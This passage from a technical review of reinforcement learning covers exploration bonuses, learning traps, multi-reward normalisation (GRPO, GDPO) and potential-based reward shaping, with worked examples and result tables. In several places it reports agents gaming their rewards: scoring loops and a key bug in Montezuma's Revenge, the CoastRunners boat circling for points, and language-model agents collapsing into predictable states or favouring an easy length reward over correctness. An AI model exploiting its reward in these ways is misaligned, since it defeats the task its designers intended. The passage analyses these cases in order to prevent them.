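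This search produces a sequence of moves that cannot cope with chance events, so a second phase trains a policy that can. Training starts near the end of the recorded route, and the starting point moves backwards as the agent improves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the final policies scored 43,791. When the archive also used the character's position, room, level and keys, they scored 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

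A robot-arm test compares Go-Explore more directly with an exploration bonus. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received no reward until it succeeded. An agent with a count-based bonus grouped states in the same way as Go-Explore but found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

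The strongest recent evidence also comes from separating the search from the reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, all making mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy in its group. If scores are tied, it duplicates the copy whose screen has the largest RND error. The search, called GowU, needs no archive or hand-made grouping of states. As with Go-Explore, a second phase trains the final policy.

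| Method | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus (2018) | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 |
| GowU (2026) | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game (2020) | 1,731,645 |

In Pitfall!, GowU scored 101,972, compared with 6,945 for Go-Explore without knowledge of the game. Novelty was essential to these results. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose among the surviving copies at random instead of by novelty, the search never completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. GowU takes its measure of novelty from RND but uses it to decide where to search next, not as a reward for training a policy. This probably accounts for much of its advantage over RND, but GowU could also restore saved games, which the RND agent could not do and most robots outside a simulator can't do either.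 The search used 400 million frames, and training the final policy took another 15 to 20 billion.

### Bonuses that mislead the agent

A bonus based on prediction error can fade before the agent has learned what matters. Most tries of lever B end in a loss, so a predictor soon learns to expect one. If each try removes 30 per cent of the predictor's remaining error, only 3 per cent is left after ten tries, but just 18 per cent of agents have seen a win by then. Shahid expected the curiosity bonus in the trap grid to fade for a similar reason.

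Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, rather than for prediction error, reduces its attraction to noise, because predictions of pure noise never improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses such a bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that many standard bonuses can favour the wrong experience even when an agent maximises them perfectly. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off. Play does not reveal this, but it keeps the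 display showing random digits and colours, which follow a rule the agent already knows.

Inspection is the better way to explore, because an agent that chooses inspection could then simulate the display, while one that chooses play may wait forever without knowing whether the alarm will ring. Yet an agent that maximises a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more always chooses play, since the display keeps producing a variety of outcomes. An agent that maximises surprise also always chooses play, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The bonus thus creates a reward-optimal trap. Viteri and colleagues also prove that total undiscounted information gain always favours better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers each of them possible, but this total is rarely practical to compute in a large task.

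An exploration bonus can also outweigh the task reward. A bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, ten times as much as a single task reward of 1. Yan, Gan and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma Revisited* that even a small bonus dominates most of training when task rewards are rare. Burda and colleagues saw that after agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they started jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in their experience.

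Yan and colleagues multiply the exploration bonus by 1 − α, where α estimates how well the agent already knows the current state. After 50 million steps of Montezuma's Revenge, this raised RND's score from 1,810 to 6,390, averaged over three runs. But the method also adds its own bonus, so the multiplier may not account for the whole gain.

The earlier model by Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky shows why the size of an exploration bonus is hard to choose. When one of two options was slightly better, an agent with a weak preference for novelty could stay with the worse option forever. A moderate preference always led it to the better option. A stronger preference made it switch back and forth, and a very strong one made its choices almost random.

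Bonuses also change while the agent is learning to earn them. An agent that updates its policy only after each episode may go to the newest state and stay there for the whole episode. If it learns from stored experience, it also trains on old bonuses for places that are no longer new. Whitney and colleagues found that a count-based bonus made SAC much worse on two of four ordinary control tasks and did not help on the other two. On versions of these tasks with rarer rewards, the bonus helped on two and hurt on two.

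Whitney and colleagues' solution is to train two policies, one only on the task reward and the other only on up-to-date bonuses. The agent multiplies their probabilities to choose its actions during training, and uses the task policy alone in tests. This method never did worse than SAC on the eight tasks, and in the hallway the agent found the near goal and then moved on to the far one. It was slower than SAC only when the sole goal was a tiny one close to the start, which random moves found sooner. They also cite a comparison across the Atari games in which no bonus method beat ε-greedy exploration. Results on Montezuma's Revenge are therefore a poor guide to how much a bonus will help on an ordinary task.

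### Bonuses for language models

Language models that learn to reason face the same problem because usually only the final answer earns a reward, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Making the model more random seems to help little. *CDE* (2025) cites studies that found no significant gains from undirected randomness, and proposes a curiosity bonus instead. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other approaches, including RND and scores for how much an answer differs in meaning from others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a bonus similar to a visit count.

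A bonus can restore the learning signal that GRPO loses when every attempt at a problem fails, but normalization can give a small bonus as much weight as a success. Suppose four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If the program adds these to the rewards before it divides by the group's standard deviation, the most novel failure gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single success among four attempts would get. Making all the bonuses ten times smaller would not change this.

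*Count Counts* (2025) avoids this by adding a scaled bonus to the advantage after normalisation. It also calculates the bonus for a whole answer from the combined uncertainty of its steps. If each of 100 steps has an uncertainty of 1, the bonus is √100 = 10, whereas adding a separate bonus for each step would give 100 and reward long answers much more. The method excludes irrelevant novelty, such as code in a mathematics task where the model can't run it.

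### Inferred pain as a learning signal

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, encourage exploration by subtracting a "pain" signal from the reward. Their agents use Q-learning on a seven-by-seven grid and earn 1 for each step spent at the food. After each step, a program computes a "happiness" score and labels the experience noxious if the score is below zero and harmless otherwise. A hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from imperfect signs, uses these labels to estimate the probability that the agent is in pain. There are two versions, "normal" and "chronic", whose settings come from a model of human pain.

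The table shows the average number of steps spent at the food when happiness depended only on the food reward.

| Signal | Food stays in place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| Normal pain | 2,280 | 3,102 |
| Chronic pain | 2,266 | 4,143 |

These gains are large, but they probably come from a constant shift in reward rather than from self-awareness. In the chronic version, each label, noxious or harmless, is as likely when the agent is in pain as when it is not, so the labels carry no information and the probability stays at about 0.78. In the normal version, the rewards in this test are never negative, so every label is "harmless" and the probability settles at about 0.05. Both signals therefore lower every reward by a nearly fixed amount, which encourages a Q-learner to explore, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

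Subtracting the constant also helps when the food moves. Without it, an agent that stays at the old spot earns 0 per step, and with the settings of the best agent without pain, its estimated value of staying falls by only 0.9 per cent per step. For the best chronic-pain agent, the constant almost exactly cancelled the reward for food, so staying earned about 0 per step while the food was there and about −0.7 per step once it had gone.

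Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic pain signal comes close to subtracting a constant. Other results fit this explanation. When the food stayed in place, adding pain brought no gain if happiness depended only on a comparison with a fixed target, and a gain of less than 1 per cent if it also depended on the agent's expectations. When happiness depended on expectations alone, the normal signal carried information, but the chronic signal still did better with moving food, at 4,198 steps against 3,896. A direct test would replace the pain signal with a constant of the same average size.

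### Traps that exploration cannot remove

More exploration cannot fix maladaptive behaviour that is optimal under the reward function. A large bonus might draw the CoastRunners boat away from its lagoon for a while, but once the bonus faded, returning would again earn the most reward. If the bonus never faded, the designer would in effect have replaced the reward.

Better exploration can even uncover new traps of this kind. While searching Montezuma's Revenge, GowU found an undocumented bug. If the character is carrying a key when it jumps from a rope onto a platform guarded by a skull, the game takes the key and awards points. A new key later appears in the first room, so an agent can repeat this endlessly without finishing the level. Players already knew of another loop, in which an agent stays in a treasure room and repeatedly collects 1,000 points.

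Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that made the search treat the bug as a death, and they discarded any test run with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. They did not try to solve either problem with more exploration.

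## Rebalancing the reward

The two scoring loops in Montezuma's Revenge earn more than finishing the level, so only a change to the reward can make finishing the better strategy. Changing the reward can also help an agent escape a learning trap by making better behaviour easier to find, but the new reward can be imbalanced too.

### When one reward outweighs the others

Language models often train on a sum of several rewards, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and brevity. Because GRPO compares attempts with each other, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies between them, and one that varies widely can outweigh the others. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of the total.

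Penalties often have this effect. *SLIC* (2026) trains small language models to tune analog circuits and gives every invalid action the same fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is −5 and two of four attempts are invalid.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage in the whole group | Advantage among valid designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | −5 | −1.00 | – |
| Invalid | −5 | −1.00 | – |
| Valid | 0.6 | +0.96 | −1 |
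| Valid and better | 0.8 | +1.03 | +1 |

When rewards are normalised over the whole group, the two valid designs get almost the same advantage, so the model learns to avoid invalid actions but learns little about what makes a circuit good. *SLIC* therefore normalises validity over the whole group and performance over the valid designs only, then combines the results.

### GDPO

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a more general remedy called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Their paper, *GDPO*, starts with an example of two attempts, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the attempts' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both double. An attempt that meets both requirements therefore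 gets no more credit than one that meets only one.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = A₁ + A₂ + …, with Aₖ = (reward k − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −2 and +2, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1. A final step normalises the sums over the whole batch, so adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

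Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can also distinguish between attempts with equal totals. In their example, three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But with equal weights, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so GDPO provides no more training signal here than GRPO.

The first experiment trained models to call software tools. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for format was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

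| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained this way never learned the format. A likely reason is that, without the division, a group that differs only in format produces a much smaller update than one in which correctness varies by several points.

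### When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

In a second experiment, models solved mathematics problems and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost all of it within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but it recovered further under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

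The next table shows AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the last two rows, the model received the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods left the model less accurate on AIME than before training. Shortening answers may reduce accuracy somewhat, but with the conditional reward, GDPO improved accuracy while still making most answers short. However, a conditional reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt is wrong.

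Reducing the weight of the length reward was less effective. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Under GRPO, this may be partly because normalisation cancels the weight when every attempt is wrong, as it does with small exploration bonuses.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect in training that rewards agreement with the majority answer. When every attempt agrees, a small auxiliary reward can determine the whole update, even if the shared answer is wrong. By contrast, *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bonus has almost no effect if it multiplies the reward of every correct attempt in a group by the same factor.

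GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so they do not cancel in this way. But by default it gives every reward the same spread, so with five rewards, correctness is only one of five equal terms. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the failure of a five-reward GDPO run to this kind of dilution, and recommends giving auxiliary rewards only for correct answers. Three variants also failed, but one was unstable and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

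### Later tests of GDPO

Two later papers compared GDPO with GRPO on models of several sizes. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the test, and Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train models to write programs.

| Test | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
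| Programming | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Programming | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Programming | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Programming | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO's benefit is therefore small and does not appear in every test. Results on image tasks are more favourable. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) also normalised each reward separately, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points on three sets of images. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2 per cent from GDPO. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards accuracy and speed, found that separate normalisation left fewer attempts with nearly identical advantages. This supports the explanation of how GDPO works, although finer distinctions between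 attempts do not guarantee a better model.

Hu and colleagues' method scored higher on average than both GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes, reaching 51.5 per cent with the largest model. It keeps the ordinary sum of rewards and uses the correlations between them to change only the number by which GRPO divides that sum. This changes how strongly the model learns from each group, but not the balance between rewards within a group. Some of the gains in this line of work may therefore come from the size of the updates rather than better balance.

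### Noise from rewards the model has mastered

Separate normalisation has its own weakness. Once a model has mastered a reward, the remaining differences between attempts are mostly noise, and dividing them by their tiny standard deviation makes them as large as real differences. In this example, adapted from He and colleagues, only the first attempt earns a reward that the model is still learning.

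| Attempt | Mastered reward | New reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.49 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.58 |

GDPO favours the second attempt because of a difference of 0.1 in a reward that hardly matters any more. He and colleagues therefore weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. For a reward of 0 or 1, this ratio is 3 if the model earns it 10 per cent of the time and 0.33 if it earns it 90 per cent of the time. The change raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score under GDPO from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent and the smaller model's by 0.2 points. This weighting could be harmful if a reward is meant to prevent a rare but serious error. If a model avoids the error 99 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.1, so the reward would have little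 weight in training.

An alternative is to fix the scale before training starts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on answers from the starting model. They normalise with these values throughout training and cap each normalised reward at five standard deviations. Noise in a mastered reward stays small because the program still divides by the original standard deviation, although GRPO can enlarge it again if nothing else varies within a group. However, the fixed scale depends on what the starting model could do. If that model earned a reward only 1 per cent of the time, each success counts as about ten standard deviations before the cap.

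Xu and colleagues tested two rules for weighting the normalised rewards. The first adjusted the weights to make every reward contribute equally to the total score, which made training oscillate. The model learned formatting quickly, so the rule cut the formatting reward's weight. The model then forgot the formatting, and the rule raised the weight again. The second rule gave more weight to rewards that were below a target or showed low confidence, and less to rewards that duplicated others.

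Physicians compared the two resulting models' answers to 100 hard medical questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred the model trained with the second rule on 32 questions and the model trained with the first on 15. Severe errors fell from 21 with the first rule to 9 with the second. Further tests removed parts of the second rule but kept the fixed scale, so they do not show how much the scale helped.

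Differences in reward scale caused problems long before language models. Early Atari agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 because scores vary so much between games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but clipping makes both worth 1. PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps the unclipped rewards and rescales the returns that the value network learns to predict.

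PopArt tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these returns. The network's last layer computes wx + b, and the value estimate is σ(wx + b) + μ. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt replaces w and b with

w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

so that every estimate stays the same. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues gave each of 57 games its own statistics, so that one agent could learn them all without the games with the largest scores dominating. PopArt rescales the total return, so it cannot correct the balance between rewards that a designer has already added together.

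### Imbalance between tasks

Even if all rewards have the same scale, an agent can learn too much from one kind of task because that kind comes up more often. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train language models to solve a series of tasks in the same environment and keep notes for later ones. In one game, four commands move the agent across a grid, but the direction assigned to each command changes between environments. A model trained too often on one arrangement might learn it as a habit and ignore its notes.

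They analyse the problem with two situations and two actions. The first action earns 0.6 in the first situation and 0.4 in the second, and the second action earns the reverse. The policy has weights, which respond to the situation, and a bias, which favours one action in both. When both situations are equally common, the bias stays at zero and the agent learns the right action for each. When the first situation makes up 80 per cent of training, the bias towards the first action initially grows faster than the weights, and the agent chooses that action in both situations. In a simulation, it still did so after 800,000 updates.

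This is a learning trap, since always choosing the first action earns 0.56 on average, only slightly less than the 0.60 earned by choosing correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent following the exact gradient eventually escapes, although some bias remains. If the second situation comes to make up 80 per cent of cases before the agent escapes, its average reward falls to 0.44.

The preference can become permanent if training includes weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling the network's parameters towards zero. This happened when the more common situation made up 70 per cent or more of training, but a 60 to 40 split did little harm. At 70 or 80 per cent, the agent is still in a learning trap, because a policy that responds to the situation scores higher even after the penalty for large parameters. At 90 per cent, always choosing the first action scores higher, at about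 0.579 compared with 0.569 for the policy learned from an even mix. Better optimisation would then not remove the habit, so the designer would have to change the mix of tasks or the weight decay.

An agent can learn tasks unevenly even when they are mixed evenly. Schaul and colleagues explained such plateaus earlier, in *Ray Interference* (2019). A policy gradient agent learns slowly when it rarely takes the better action. If it succeeds at one task half the time and at another 5 per cent of the time, the average push towards the correct action is about five times as strong for the first task. If the tasks share parameters and progress on the first makes the agent worse at the second, the push for the second gets even weaker. The agent masters the first task, stays on a plateau, and makes progress on the second only after it has little left to learn from the first. Supervised learners are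 less prone to this because they see the right answer even when they would rarely have chosen it.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy the same

Designers often add rewards for progress towards a distant goal, which can create a new trap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell recall an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles. They showed that a designer can avoid such loops by giving each state s a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and adding this reward to every move from s to s′:

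F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any route, each potential that one move adds is subtracted by the next, once discounting is included:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

Here T is the number of moves. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other shaping reward based on states and actions can guarantee an unchanged best policy for every task.

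One example is a corridor with a start, two squares and a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.9. The potentials are 1 at the start, 2 and 3 on the two squares, and 0 at the goal. The table compares shaping based on these potentials with a simple bonus of 4 for every step towards the goal.

| Route | Original return | With potentials | With the simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8.10 | 7.10 | 18.94 |
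| One step back on the way | 6.56 | 5.56 | 19.34 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | −1 | 21.05 |

The potentials lower every return by exactly 1, so the order of the policies stays the same. The simple bonus reverses that order, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. The potentials still help an agent that has just started learning, because the first two moves towards the goal earn 0.8 and 0.7 immediately, and a move from the first square back to the start loses 1.1.

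Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a Q-learner, this kind of shaping has the same effect as different starting values. If one agent receives the shaping reward and starts with all estimates at zero, and another receives no shaping but starts each estimate at Φ(s), their estimates in any state always differ by Φ(s). The difference is the same for every action, so both agents make the same choices under ε-greedy and softmax rules. Subtracting 3 from both levers' rewards, which freed the greedy agent earlier, is an example of this shaping, with a potential of 3 before the pull and 0 after it.

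Potential-based shaping can therefore free an agent from a learning trap, but it cannot remove a reward-optimal trap. Potentials that rise along the race course might draw the CoastRunners boat forward early in training, but circling in the lagoon would still earn more than finishing. Badly chosen potentials can also make a learning trap worse, because they act like misleading starting values. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, says a reward should ideally keep the best policy, be informative and be interpretable. Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the same.

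That guarantee holds only if the potential does not depend on the agent's policy and the designer removes the last state's potential when a time limit ends the episode. If that potential is left in place, the agent earns something for stopping near the goal. In the corridor, stopping on the square next to the goal after two moves would leave a discounted potential of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how a shaping reward that looks safe can fail. Language model agents did household tasks in a text simulator and earned a reward of 10 for success. They also predicted what they would observe next, and earned a small reward whenever a prediction was more accurate than the one before. These small rewards cancel over an episode, as in the corridor, and never add up to more than 0.1. Yet in every run that kept them under ordinary GRPO normalisation, the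 agents ended up in situations they could predict almost perfectly, and their success rate fell to about zero.

The potential was the accuracy of the agent's own predictions, so the guarantee did not apply. When every attempt failed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also made the small prediction reward count as much as a large one. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents without the prediction reward.

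### Tuning, scheduling and constraints

Designers usually set the weights of a reward by trial and error. Ni and colleagues warn that the agent may ignore a rule if the penalty for breaking it is too small, and that training can become numerically unstable if the penalty is too large. Rewards that guide the agent towards a goal can likewise be too weak to influence its behaviour, or so strong that it pursues them for their own sake.

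A reward that works after such tuning may work only with the algorithm it was tuned for. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) confirms in computer experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, and reports similar overfitting in observations of experts designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was on its own, although agents maximise total reward, so some of their rewards specified the wrong task.

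A tuned reward is likely to overfit to the algorithm it was tuned with, because learning traps depend on the algorithm as well as the reward. A bonus that gets one agent past a trap may only distract another that would never have entered it. Testing the reward with a second algorithm is a simple way to check for overfitting.

A schedule changes the reward weights during training. In their work on visual reasoning, Chen and colleagues have a model write down the relevant facts in an image and then answer from those facts alone. The penalty for long lists of facts starts at zero and grows steadily, so that the model can learn to write useful lists before it has to shorten them. Over the same period, their formula lowers the weight on the reward for answering with the image in view from 1 to 0. By the end, the length penalty has replaced that reward, but accuracy still counts because the model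 also earns a reward for answering correctly from its list.

Whether a schedule works also depends on timing. When Wang gradually reduced the prediction reward, the agent still collapsed. The agent avoided collapse only when Wang removed the reward during the short period when it was helping, and a designer may not recognise that period until it is over.

A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The designer might allow one crash in 20 episodes, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight λ after each update:

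λ ← max(0, λ + η(crash rate − limit))

The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. If the agent crashes too often, the penalty grows, and if it stays within the limit, the penalty shrinks. An agent that has stopped moving to avoid crashes is well within the limit, so its penalty falls until moving becomes worthwhile again. A fixed penalty cannot adjust in this way. Ni and colleagues cite a proof that a sufficiently large fixed penalty can enforce a constraint without changing the best permitted policy, but the proof gives no method for calculating the size needed.

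Adjustable weights can overshoot, as they did under the rule that made Xu and colleagues' training oscillate. Stooke and colleagues reported the same problem in constrained reinforcement learning in 2020 and reduced it by making the weight also respond to how fast violations were rising or falling.

A strict limit can also bring back the inaction trap. Suppose η is 0.1, the limit is one crash in 20 episodes, and an untrained agent crashes in every episode. The weight rises by 0.095 per update and reaches 19 after 200 updates. If the agent then stops moving, the weight falls by only 0.005 per update and takes 3,800 updates to return to zero. By then the agent may almost never try to move, so it may not discover that the penalty is now zero. If the limit is zero crashes, the weight never falls.
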